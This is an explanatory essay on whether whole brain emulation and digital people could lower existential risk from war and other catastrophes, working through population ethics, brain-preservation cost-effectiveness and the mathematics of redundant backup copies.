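# Could Digital People Reduce Existential Risk from War, Climate Change and Other Catastrophes?

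## What digital people are and what is claimed for them

Digital people are hypothetical persons whose minds run on computers instead of in biological brains. They would think and feel as human beings do and have the same moral standing. The usual example is a software copy of a particular human brain. Researchers call the technology for making such a copy whole brain emulation, and most other people call it mind uploading. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but neuroscientists, philosophers and economists have studied the prospect for decades because its consequences could be large. Some writers expect digital people to make humanity safer, because people living as software, in many copies and many places, might survive a nuclear war or a ruined climate that would kill all biological humans.

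### How whole brain emulation would work

*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is the most detailed early plan. The roadmap, which grew out of an expert workshop the year before, describes how to scan a brain, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model.

For the scan, technicians would separate the brain from other tissue, fix it chemically, perhaps stain it, and then cut it up, because most imaging methods cannot handle large volumes. The cuts would have to be clean enough that software could match each nerve fibre with its continuation on the other side. The thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair, and the workshop's consensus was that a scan would need to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres throughout the brain. This process destroys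 the brain, so on the main route the original person would be dead before the emulation starts. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss gentler methods, such as replacing a living brain bit by bit, only in an appendix.

Software would then turn the images into a database of the brain's parts and connections. It would have to correct distortions, make up for lost data, trace every cell, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another) and estimate the numbers needed to model each cell's behavior. Computational neuroscientists would have to supply the equations for how each kind of part responds to signals. The whole model would then have to run on hardware with enough memory and processing power, with a simulated body and possibly simulated surroundings, so that the emulated brain has something to sense and act on.

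All of this assumes that researchers can copy a brain without understanding it as a whole, as long as they know its parts and the local rules by which those parts change one another from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption non-organicism. Suppose a brain combines colour, shape and movement into a single perception through rhythmic firing across many neurons. A model with the right neurons and connections would reproduce the rhythm even if its engineer had never heard of it, because the rhythm arises from those neurons and connections. Sandberg and Bostrom add in the roadmap that researchers still need some theory to tell which data matter, and some grasp of higher functions to test whether an emulation is working.

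The plan also requires scale separation, which means that below some level of detail the fine structure no longer has to be modelled piece by piece. Computers have such a level, so a programmer can emulate an old machine by reproducing its bits and logic without modelling the electrons. Turbulent water has none, and predicting its large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain turned out to be like turbulent water in this respect. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants placed the cut-off somewhere between networks of individually firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two thought that early emulations might need finer detail, down to the state and position of protein complexes. In a later forecasting report, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*,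 Sandberg allowed that the technology is "possibly not even feasible in theory".

Brain emulation could succeed to different degrees. An emulation might show only the general activity of a human brain, such as sleep and waking. A better one would learn and behave as people in general do, and a still better one would keep most of one individual's memories and skills. The roadmap also lists the ability to fill a human social role, conscious experience, and continuity with the original person, but sets these aside as too poorly understood. Calling emulations "digital people" assumes that they are conscious, an assumption not every philosopher would make.

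### What running as software would allow

Most of the properties that writers ascribe to digital people follow from a piece of notation in one of the roadmap's footnotes. Let x(t) stand for the complete state of a brain at time t: the strength of every synapse, say, and the electrical condition of every neuron. A rule f combines that state with the inputs I from the senses and gives the next state:

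x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A program that reproduces only the brain's outward responses is a simulation. To be an emulation, it must also follow the same rule f, once the brain's states are translated into the program's. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no program will track one exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's noise.

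A digital person's state can be saved in a file. Loading that file onto a second machine creates a second person with all the first person's memories up to when the file was saved, and the two become different as their experiences differ. Stopping the program pauses the person, who would notice no gap on restarting. A saved file also serves as a backup, so loading one from last year restores the person as they were then, with no memory of anything since.

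Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can be copied exactly and almost instantly wherever there is hardware to run it, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. A digital person's speed is also adjustable, since it depends only on how many times per second the computer applies the rule f. Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people do, because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. Running faster takes more hardware, at first roughly twice as much for twice the speed. A digital person short of money could run slowly at lower cost.

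Digital people would also have no need to eat, drink or breathe, and pollution, disease and old age would not affect them. Holden Karnofsky, a blogger and philanthropic grant-maker, describes them in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) as potentially free from every material need except computing resources. They could live anywhere that computers can run, he argues, which would make other planets and stars much easier to settle. Computers need power, cooling, repair and spare parts, but not harvests or breathable air, and the argument that digital people could reduce the risk from catastrophes relies on this difference.

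Any digital mind could have copies, backups, changes of speed and freedom from hunger, whether or not it came from a brain. Shulman and Bostrom write about machine minds in general and mention uploaded humans only in passing. In a companion piece, Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky says that most of his claims would hold for any digital beings that had moral value and were at least as skilful as people are now. But only a scan of an existing brain could carry someone now alive through a disaster, and only an emulation would start with human memories and motives that no designer had to specify. With minds built in other ways, there is also a risk that ability and feeling will be separated. Karnofsky imagines a world of highly capable systems that feel nothing, alongside digital beings that feel a great deal and can do very little.

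### Global catastrophe and existential risk

Whether digital people could save humanity depends on the threat. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the term "existential risk" for any risk that, if the worst happened, would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with harm it could not recover from, while a global catastrophe need only do serious damage worldwide.

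A nuclear war that killed several billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors kept farming, rebuilt their cities over some generations and in time recovered their science. It would be existential if the last survivors starved, or if their descendants never again rose above bare subsistence. Bostrom counted moderate global warming, a world war with conventional weapons and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan among the disasters that humanity could endure. He treated an all-out war between Russia and the United States as an existential risk because nobody can be sure that humanity would come through it.

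The probability therefore has two factors:

P(existential catastrophe through war) = P(war) × P(no recovery, given war)

To take invented figures, if there were a 20 per cent chance of war in a century and a 5 per cent chance that humanity would never recover from it, the existential risk from war would be 1 per cent. Halving either chance would halve this risk, but only reducing the chance of war would also make the billions of deaths it would cause less likely.

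Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, not to the human species, so a future in which biological humans had died out and digital ones flourished would not automatically count as a catastrophe. Whether humanity would have survived in any sense worth caring about is a separate dispute. The definition also covers more than extinction. Bostrom used "shriek" for an outcome in which a technologically enhanced civilisation arises but attains only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Karnofsky describes how digital people might end up in one. A ruler who controlled the software of a virtual world could program it to return to an earlier state whenever his power was in danger, and since the inhabitants need not age or die, his regime could last as long as the servers did. The population would be backed up and very hard to destroy, but its potential might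 be permanently lost.

### From Martin's proposal to Smart's claim

Mind uploading began as a hope for individuals. In 1971 the gerontologist George M. Martin published a short article called "Brief proposal on immortality: an interim solution". *First mind uploading proposal, 1971* (Prisco, 2010) reprints its central passage. Martin assumed that science would continue to advance and eventually find ways to transfer the information stored in frozen brains to computers far more powerful than our own nerve cells. The uploaded people would join a family of "post-somatic" beings (beings that have left the body behind) and speed up cultural evolution beyond anything then imaginable. A reader of Prisco's blog pointed out that Arthur C. Clarke had used the idea in fiction some years earlier, though without going into how it might be done. The reprinted passage is about escaping death and enriching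 culture, and doesn't mention war or the fate of the species.

The idea of backups extended the argument from one person's survival to everyone's. *Indefinite Survival through Backup Copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) is a short technical report on that idea. John Smart made the boldest version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and calculation. A 2022 essay there had urged philanthropists to pay for the chemical preservation of dying people's brains. One reader objected that preservation alone saves nobody, because it replaces a near-certain death with the risk that an existential catastrophe strikes before anyone can revive the preserved. Smart replied that the reader had not thought hard enough about what comes after biology. Once humanity can preserve and emulate minds, he wrote, those minds are as safe as the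 whole network of their backups, and with redundant storage on and off Earth "x-risks themselves become negligible".

Smart is a co-founder of the Brain Preservation Foundation, and in *The Personal and Social Value of Brain Preservation* (2018) he had already defended the practice against the doubts of Susan Blackmore, one of the foundation's own advisers. His forum comment makes the claim as part of a larger theory that the universe tends to protect advanced complexity and that life on Earth-like planets normally outgrows its dependence on planets and suns. He offers no model or estimate. His claim concerns the second factor in the product above, the chance that humanity never recovers. He argues that a war may still happen, but that storing copies out of its reach would reduce this chance to almost zero.

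Other writers who take digital minds seriously claim much less than this. The EA Forum's entry *Whole brain emulation* records that in 2022 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours rated the subject a "potential highest priority area", which is a judgement about its importance, not its safety. Karnofsky regards digital immortality through backups as "small potatoes" compared with the economic and political effects, and thinks a world of digital people could turn out very good or very bad, depending on how its early years go. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe and that naively deferring to them could be disastrous for humanity. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston does connect brain preservation with lower existential risk, but for a different reason. As the Cryonics Society summarises his argument, dying people who could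 hope for later revival would have less reason to want a reckless race to superintelligent AI for quick cures.

Some commenters on another forum post, *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death*, express doubts. A former neuroscientist supports preservation and hopes to have it for the whole family, but would first give money to reducing existential risk, since the people of the far future may vastly outnumber those alive now. Another commenter calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 per cent would save 800,000 of eight billion people in expectation. If that took between $100 million and $1 billion, it would cost $125 to $1,250 per person, which is cheaper than even optimistic estimates for preserving a brain. Both commenters treat preservation and reducing existential risk as competing causes, but if Smart is right, preservation is a large part of how to reduce the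 risk. A third commenter is unsure whether preservation would raise or lower the risk. People who expect to live for millennia might take better care of the future, but a large number of preserved patients waiting for emulation could also become a reason to rush the technology before anyone had thought through its dangers.

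## Two meanings of "offsetting" a catastrophe

The forum commenters were asking which cause does more good, while Smart was claiming that emulated minds would make an existential catastrophe less likely. The word "offset" can cover both ideas. Digital people might offset the danger of war through risk reduction, by making it less likely that humanity dies out or never recovers. Or they might offset it through value compensation, by adding so many good lives that the world is better on balance even though the danger is as great as ever.

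Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance this century of an event that would kill everyone on Earth. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. Engineers then create 80 billion happy digital people and house them in data centres on Earth, which the same event would destroy. The chance of extinction is still 1 per cent, and it would be the same if they had created 80 trillion. But the expected number of deaths rises to 880 million, because the event would now kill eleven times as many people.

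Risk reduction is also possible without compensation. A single inactive backup on the Moon adds no happy life to the world, but it might lower the risk slightly if a machine there could restart it after a catastrophe.

### What the extra lives are worth

How much the 80 billion lives can compensate for depends on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how many people there should be. The total view holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. On this view, creating 80 billion happy people is an enormous good, even if their lives end early. Whether it outweighs a 1 per cent risk of extinction depends on how many future lives extinction would prevent.

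If humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for a million years, with about 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. One per cent of that is a trillion, and a civilisation that can copy people might manage a trillion good lives in advance. But Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *It's Good To Create Happy People*, puts the possible number of future people on the order of 10^52. One per cent of that is 10^50, far more people than could live on Earth before the event. Estimates that large typically assume that civilisation spreads through space, which would be much easier for digital people, so the technology that makes compensation easier also increases the loss to be compensated.

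Not everyone who gives future people equal weight thinks that preventing extinction must come first. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) answer the question in their title, *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, with "not in standard population models". According to a forum summary of their paper, *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, they class reducing extinction risk with other projects whose benefit comes mainly from changing how many people or years of life there are. Creating large numbers of digital people would fit the same class, so it could seriously rival reducing extinction risk as a way of doing good, while leaving that risk unchanged.

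Value compensation fares much worse on person-affecting views, which hold that adding happy people to the world is morally neutral (EJT 2024, *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*). On these views, the 80 billion compensate for nothing. Behind them lies a doubt that the philosopher Derek Parfit took seriously in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, about whether anything "could be bad if it would be bad for no one". Someone who is never created is not there to miss anything. EJT and Bentham's Bulldog both reject person-affecting views, but if they are right, it follows only that the extra lives in the invented case are good, and the 1 per cent stays the same.

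Uploading people who already exist differs from creating new people because a person-affecting view counts the benefit to existing people. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that even a small chance of anti-ageing treatment or uploading might mean that most of a living person's expected well-being lies in the far future. *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) likewise disputes the assumption that the people who will exist whatever we choose must be few. Both arguments give people with person-affecting views more reason to care whether civilisation survives, but neither offers a substitute for its survival.

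Value compensation also permits trades that many people would refuse. *Repugnance and replacement* discusses a choice between a population with good lives and a far larger one with lives barely worth living. Choosing the larger population can mean killing the first group and replacing it with the second. On the total view, this exchange is better if the new population is large enough, but it conflicts with person-affecting intuitions because it is worse for the existing people. Someone who says that digital people would make up for the loss of biological humanity may be proposing an exchange of this kind.

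### Whether a thousand copies are a thousand lives

Even on the total view, a count of digital people may overstate the value they add, because the easiest way to make many of them is to copy a few. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent imagines a group of terminally ill 21-year-olds whose brains are intact. Researchers have just enough time to scan them, and can then run N lives on sealed computers that have no effect on the outside world. They can give one life to each of N patients, or run the life of one patient, Alice, N times. All the lives would be equally good, and every run of Alice would be identical, including its chance events, which the computers would take from one stored list. Running Alice N times needs only one scan, so anyone who simply adds up the value of lives should choose that option.

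Kent resists this conclusion and distinguishes two objections to it. The weaker, "replication inferiority", is that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives, and the stronger, "replication futility", is that they are worth no more than one life. If one life has value V, a billion runs of Alice are worth a billion V under plain addition, but only V under replication futility. Under replication inferiority, they could be worth anything in between. For instance, if each run were worth half as much as the one before, the total would never reach 2V.

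The usual reason for diminishing returns does not apply here. People value the eleventh orange less than the first because they tire of oranges. But nobody meets the Alices, and no Alice remembers another. Kent still finds it hard to believe that creating a universe with a billion identical Alices would be as good as creating one with a billion different people. It may also seem unjust to give Alice every life and the other patients none.

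Making the copies slightly different does not avoid the problem. If one run of Alice differs from another only in a shade of colour that she sees for a moment, that difference can hardly raise the second run's value from nothing to V, so near-identical copies must be worth nearly as little as identical ones. Deciding where the discount ends would require a measure of the distance between two lives, and Kent does not offer one. He warns that such a measure could become a lightly coded way to dehumanise disfavoured groups, and thinks any sensible measure may have to treat any two human beings now alive as infinitely far apart.

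Most real digital people would be unlike the sealed Alices. Copies who took different jobs and made different friends would soon lead different lives, and Kent's doubts would weaken as they grew apart. The doubts apply most to plans to compensate for a risk easily by running one pleasant life over and over. They do not count against backups. Kent quotes Parfit on a person whose body a machine destroys and then rebuilds in two places. Parfit judged this fate "about as good as ordinary survival", neither close to death nor clearly twice as good as living on. By that standard, one copy can preserve almost everything that matters in Alice's survival, but a second adds little.

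### Three factors and a missing pathway

For risk reduction, some probability has to fall. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three defences that a danger must get past before it can end humanity. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening at all. Response stops it from growing into a global one. Resilience allows humanity to come through a global catastrophe, because people live scattered over the planet, some of them out of contact for months at a time or with several years' food in store. The risk is the product of the chances of getting past each defence:

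p = c × g × e

In this formula, c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then leads to collapse or mass death worldwide, and e is the chance that humanity never recovers from that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define e only as the chance of extinction, but the multiplication works the same way for any permanent loss.

Suppose the chance of war is again 20 per cent. A war has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of never recovering from such a catastrophe, which together give the 5 per cent chance of no recovery. The existential risk is still 1 per cent. Cutting the chance of war by ten percentage points would reduce that risk to 0.5 per cent, while cutting the chance that humanity never recovers from a catastrophe by ten points would eliminate it. Backups that guaranteed recovery would achieve the second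 cut, but the world would still face a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that might kill billions.

The same hazard can end humanity in more than one way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two examples involving nuclear war. In the first, a faulty warning system leads a nuclear power to attack, and everyone dies in the nuclear winter that follows, when smoke cools the planet and harvests fail. In the second, a conventional war escalates to nuclear weapons and some people survive, but they never rebuild, and a later disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided kills them. Digital people might survive the nuclear winter in the first example because they don't eat. In the second, the world loses the industry that makes and repairs computers, so subsistence farmers might last longer than digital people.

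Let N be the number of digital people. N appears in none of the three factors, so anyone who claims that raising N lowers p must say which of c, g and e it lowers, and how. This is the missing-pathway objection. It draws on Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who point out that extinction can become less likely only if some particular risk does, and that this risk must then have a smaller chance of getting past at least one defence. Such a mechanism may exist, but a large or happy population is not in itself a mechanism.

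A larger population lowers e only to the extent that its members can fail separately. Supporters might argue that a disaster that kills 99.9 per cent of people leaves 8 million survivors out of 8 billion, but 80 million out of 80 billion. This assumes that the disaster spares a fixed share of people. In practice, people survive because they were far away, sheltered, or lucky in a way that others were not. If all 80 billion depend on one power grid, a single failure can stop them all.

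Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest essay on the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, suggests that fast-thinking uploads might solve threats such as global warming and nuclear weapons before these get out of hand, which would lower c or g. It also notes that Hanson expects uploads to crowd into a few giant cities, where "just a few big bombs" could wipe out the entire population. That population would be vast but have a high e. The essay calls the balance of benefit and danger "murky".

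Karnofsky lists large effects of digital people in five areas: productivity, social science, control of the environment, settlement of space and the stability of societies. He does not list a lower risk of catastrophe. Settling space comes closest, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention settlements on other planets as a possible guard against disasters that reach everywhere on Earth. But they also note that some scholars expect expansion into space to increase other risks.

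Writers who warn of extinction must show a complete pathway too. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a chain that runs from a hazard through its spread, failed intervention, a civilisation-scale catastrophe and failed recovery to an existential outcome. They insist that every link needs its own argument, since evidence for one is not evidence for the whole chain. A claim that some technology would save humanity should pass the same test. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that blocking one link lowers the risk from that pathway but may leave others open.

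### The argument with its premises stated

Supporters of digital people can meet the objection by saying what the mechanism is. Their argument then has five premises:

1. Copies fail independently enough that one catastrophe is unlikely to destroy them all.
2. Either the survivors' hardware also survives and someone can maintain it, or digital people make the hazard itself less likely.
3. Digital people arrive before the catastrophe.
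4. The transition to a world with digital people adds less existential risk than they remove.
5. The survivors count as humanity's survival.

If all five are true, digital people reduce existential risk.

How many of the other premises are needed depends on which half of premise 2 the argument uses. If digital people prevented a war, biological humans would live on, so it would not matter whether copies fail independently or whether digital survivors count as humanity. Of the other premises, only 3 and 4 would be needed. Smart's argument from backups relies on recovery and needs all five premises. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about 17 per cent.

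Most of the premises are also matters of degree, and a short formula shows how they limit one another:

net reduction = a × s × p − t

In this formula, p is the existential risk over some period without digital people, a is the share of that risk still to come when they arrive, s is the share of that remaining risk they remove, and t is the risk the transition adds. If p is 1 per cent, and digital people arrive when half the risk has passed and remove half of what is left, they reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points. A transition that adds more than this makes the world more dangerous. Even perfect protection could remove only 0.5 points, because half the risk has already passed.

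Smart's claim that existential risks become negligible concerns only s. It assumes premise 5, which is not in the formula and depends on what people value. For example, a surviving digital population might be unconscious or live in misery.

### Brain preservation against direct risk reduction

Donors cannot buy digital people today, but they can pay to preserve brains for later emulation. *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death* argues that this may be among the best uses of charitable money. Its case rests on the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in good health. If preserving a person costs $10,000 and gives them a 1 per cent chance of revival into a life of 10,000 good years, the cost is $100 per expected QALY, the same figure the post gives for malaria nets.

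One commenter estimated that a 0.01 per cent cut in extinction risk would save an expected 800,000 lives, at $125 to $1,250 each. The estimate counted only people now alive, which is the method most favourable to preservation. By comparison, a $10,000 preservation with a 1 per cent chance of revival costs $1 million per expected revival.

The commenter assumed that people who escaped extinction would live as long and as well as people revived from storage, and thought this reasonable for a catastrophe caused by AI but not for a pandemic. The table instead gives people who escape only 40 more years each. It keeps the post's figures of 10,000 years for revived people and a 1 per cent chance of success.

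| Use of the money | Cost per expected survivor | Years gained by each | Cost per expected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering extinction risk, $100 million for 0.01 per cent | $125 | 40 | about $3 |
| Lowering extinction risk, $1 billion for 0.01 per cent | $1,250 | 40 | about $31 |
| Preservation in fluid, $3,000 | $300,000 | 10,000 | $30 |
| Preservation, $10,000 | $1 million | 10,000 | $100 |
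| Chemical fixation followed by deep cooling, $28,000 | $2.8 million | 10,000 | $280 |

On these figures, direct risk reduction is usually more cost-effective, but the cheapest preservation is about as cost-effective as the most expensive risk reduction. A follow-up post, *Questioning assumptions*, argues that preservation in fluid could be cost-effective. Its author discloses working as a research scientist at Oregon Brain Preservation. The 1 per cent figure is the least well supported in the table. The original post uses it as an illustration, and its author admits having "no idea how people are making these probability estimates".

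Estimates of the price of risk reduction are not much firmer. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* uses a median funding bar of 2.17 × 10^-13 of extinction risk averted per dollar. At that rate, averting a 0.01 per cent risk of extinction costs about $460 million, or $576 a life, which is well within the commenter's range. But a funding bar is the standard a project must meet to deserve money, and it does not show that any project has met it. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates $1,250 a life for work against nuclear war. It assumes a 40 per cent chance of war within a century, 5 billion deaths if war comes, and a cost of $25 billion to remove a hundredth of the risk. The $25 billion figure comes from work on biological risks, for lack of an estimate for nuclear ones. The preservation post's author accepted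 the commenter's conclusion on the condition that someone can identify a way to buy the 0.01 per cent reduction at that price.

The 0.01 per cent also has to mean a hundredth of a percentage point of total risk. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent and a project removes 0.01 per cent of that risk, it saves 8,000 people in expectation. Each life then costs a hundred times as much, between $12,500 and $125,000.

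Not every way of preventing extinction saves 8 billion people. The commenter noted that refuges, which shelter a few survivors so that the species can continue, leave nearly everyone else to die. Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* explains that, if we count only people now alive, the difference between the first two outcomes is far greater than the difference between the last two. Counting every future generation may reverse the order. A refuge that turned the worst outcome into the middle one would save 80 million people instead of 8 billion, so its cost per life would also rise a hundredfold, and preservation would look cheap by comparison. The 800,000 figure therefore suits projects that lower c or g, whereas backups, like refuges, are meant to lower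 e.

Counting future people favours risk reduction far more strongly. The essay with the funding bar multiplies that bar by 1.4 × 10^52 future lives and gets about 3 × 10^39 lives per dollar. Its author once accepted this reasoning but now disputes it. Preservation also loses most of its appeal on the total view, because a society able to revive the dead could presumably create new people instead. The preservation post concedes that nearly all the QALYs depend on the view that extending a life is better than replacing it with a new one.

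The two causes are partly complementary, since nobody will revive the preserved if civilisation collapses first. But to compete as risk reduction, preservation would have to lower the risk itself. At $10,000 each, $1 billion would preserve 100,000 people. To match the expensive end of direct risk reduction through risk reduction alone, preserving them would have to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Apart from any effect that the hope of revival has on the living, stored brains lower none of the three factors, because they can't prevent a war, contain a disaster or rebuild a power station until someone turns them into digital people.

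## How much protection copies give

The argument's first premise is that if digital people could copy themselves as often as they liked, the copies would mostly fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong's report on backup copies shows mathematically that a slowly growing number of copies has a real chance of lasting for ever, but this result depends almost entirely on the copies failing independently.

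### Surviving for ever

Anything with a fixed chance µ of perishing each year will eventually perish. Its chance of lasting T years is (1 − µ)^T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. If µ is 0.1, the chance of lasting ten years is 35 per cent, and the chance of lasting a hundred is less than 0.003 per cent.

Suppose there are N copies in different places, each with the same chance µ of failing in a year, and that the surviving copies quickly replace any that fail. Sandberg and Armstrong have individuals in mind, but a copy could also be an archive that holds the files of a whole population. If the failures are independent, the chance that all N copies fail in the same year is µ^N. If µ is 0.1, a second copy reduces the yearly risk of losing them all from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and six copies reduce it to one in a million.

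Six copies would still not last for ever. Their chance of surviving a million years is about 37 per cent, and for ten million years it is less than 0.005 per cent. The number of copies therefore has to grow. If there are N(t) copies in year t, the chance of surviving every year is

P = (1 − µ^N(1)) × (1 − µ^N(2)) × (1 − µ^N(3)) × …

As long as there is always at least one copy, this product is greater than zero if the sum of the yearly risks, µ^N(1) + µ^N(2) + µ^N(3) + …, converges, meaning it stays below some fixed number however many terms one adds. The chance of losing every copy after year T can't exceed the sum of the yearly risks after T. If the whole sum converges, the sum after T is below 1 for a late enough T, so anyone who survives to year T has some chance of never dying.

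Adding one copy a year is more than enough. With µ at 0.1 the risks are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the chance of surviving for ever is 89 per cent. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that much slower growth will do. They set N(t) = log_a(t), the power of a that equals t, where a is a number between 1 and 1/µ. The risk in year t is then

µ^(log_a t) = t^(−b), where b = log_a(1/µ)

The sum of these terms converges when b is greater than 1, which is the case when a is less than 1/µ.

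Taken literally, the rule gives no copies in year 1, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Starting from one copy, with N(t) = 1 + log_a(t), fixes this and leaves the proof intact. With µ = 0.1, a = 2 and N(t) rounded down to whole copies, there is one copy in year 1, two in years 2 and 3, three in years 4 to 7, and so on. Each stage lasts twice as long as the one before but has a tenth of the yearly risk, so its total risk is a fifth as large. The risks for all the stages add up to 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.004 + … = 0.125, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 88 per cent. This requires 20 copies after a million years and 30 after a billion. Starting with three copies instead of one raises the chance to about 99.9 per cent.

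The scheme fails if a is too large. With a = 20, each new copy is added only after the elapsed time has grown twentyfold. Each stage is then 20 times as long as the last but only ten times safer per year, so its total risk is twice as high, and eventual loss is certain.

Physical limits allow growth this slow. Copies can't spread faster than light, so Sandberg and Armstrong calculate that their number could grow at most with the cube of time, which is still vastly faster than a logarithm.

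### Finding and replacing lost copies

All of this assumes that someone keeps replacing lost copies. Without replacement, six copies that each have a 10 per cent yearly risk of being lost have a 97 per cent chance of all being gone within 50 years. With replacement, the chance of losing all six in the same year during those 50 years is about one in 20,000.

The copying itself is a light burden. If a share µ of the copies fails each year, (1 − µ)N(t) remain. To reach next year's number, the survivors have to multiply by

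R = N(t+1) / ((1 − µ)N(t))

Under logarithmic growth, N(t+1)/N(t) tends to 1, so R tends to 1/(1 − µ), which is about 1.11 for µ = 0.1. If one of ten copies fails, the nine survivors need to make one more. Sandberg and Armstrong give the limit as 1/µ, which here would be 10 and would turn the nine survivors into ninety. This appears to be a slip. They multiply the population by µ, the share that fails, when they should multiply it by 1 − µ, the share that survives. The correction helps their case whenever a copy is more likely to survive the year than to fail. If one copy in a thousand fails each year, the survivors need to increase by about 0.1 per cent rather than a thousandfold.

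Noticing a loss is harder than repairing it. Altman and Landau (2019), in *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies*, simulated library collections stored on several institutions' servers. Three copies checked once a year protected a collection better than five that were never checked. Five copies checked yearly kept a collection intact for a century across the whole plausible range of disk quality, but only if half of the institutions survived for at least eight to ten years.

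Copies protect data much less if nobody checks them, because a corrupted file looks like a good one until someone opens it. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues calculate that two disks holding the same data have a 79 per cent chance of losing data within 50 years if nobody looks for hidden damage. Checking three times a year reduces the chance to 0.8 per cent. A dormant archive of minds that nobody inspects would therefore be far less safe than its number of copies suggests.

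### Copies that share a fate

The formula µ^N holds only if copies fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since copies could all live around one unstable star, or large collections of backups could attract terrorists. They propose making more copies. Suppose that M copies whose failures are partly linked are as safe as N independent ones. If M has to be the square of N, then the 20 copies needed after a million years become 400, and the 30 needed after a billion years become 900. Even if M has to grow exponentially with N, the required number of copies rises only about in proportion to time.

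They illustrate this with a toy case in which a fraction r of the copies share exactly the same fate and the rest are independent. The copies that share a fate survive or perish together, so they count as one. The chance of losing everything is

µ^(1 + (1 − r)M)

and matching N independent copies takes M = (N − 1)/(1 − r). If r is 0.9, it takes 50 copies to equal six independent ones, because 45 of the 50 count as a single copy and the other five count separately. If r is 0.99, it takes 500. By the same reasoning, a thousand copies in three data centres count as three if each centre stands or falls as a whole. When r reaches 1, every copy shares the same fate and no number is enough.

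Baker and colleagues represent correlation differently. In their model copies fail one after another, and data disappear only if every other copy fails before anyone has repaired the first. A factor α, between 0 and 1, shortens the wait for the next failure once one copy has failed. Each additional copy multiplies the average time until data loss by

α × (average time to failure) / (time to repair)

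Baker and colleagues give the example of a disk that fails about once in 1.4 million hours and takes 20 minutes to repair. If failures are independent, each extra copy makes the data last about four million times longer. Under the strongest correlation they consider, an extra copy makes the data last only ten times longer. They conclude that adding copies without making them more independent does not help much.

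Altman and Landau also simulated shocks that removed several servers at once. When shocks that destroyed three servers were frequent, quick repair mattered more than an extra copy. Even nine copies with monthly checks could not protect the collection, while eight copies with weekly checks might.

In all three models, more copies or faster repair can make up for correlated failures, because some copies usually survive any one event and can be used to replace the ones that were lost. If a catastrophe destroys every copy, there are none left to make replacements from.

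### The floor under the risk

Let c be the yearly chance of a common-mode failure, a single cause that destroys every copy together. All the copies can disappear through this one cause or, if it doesn't occur, through N separate failures:

P(all copies lost) = c + (1 − c)µ^N

The table uses invented figures, with µ = 0.1 and c = 0.01.

| Number of copies | Yearly risk if failures are independent | Yearly risk with c = 0.01 |
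|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.099% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 1% |

Having a million copies instead of six lowers the yearly risk by only about one in a million. Halving c would lower it about 5,000 times as much. The first few copies are still well worth having, because a single copy has about a 0.001 per cent chance of surviving a century, while either six or a million copies have about a 37 per cent chance.

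*Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, states as a general rule that redundancy can never bring the total risk below the risk from a common cause. Safety engineers estimate that risk with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures caused by events that disable the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives typical values of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values where components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. In the table, the common cause accounts for about 9 per cent of a single copy's risk, near the top of the range for well-designed equipment.

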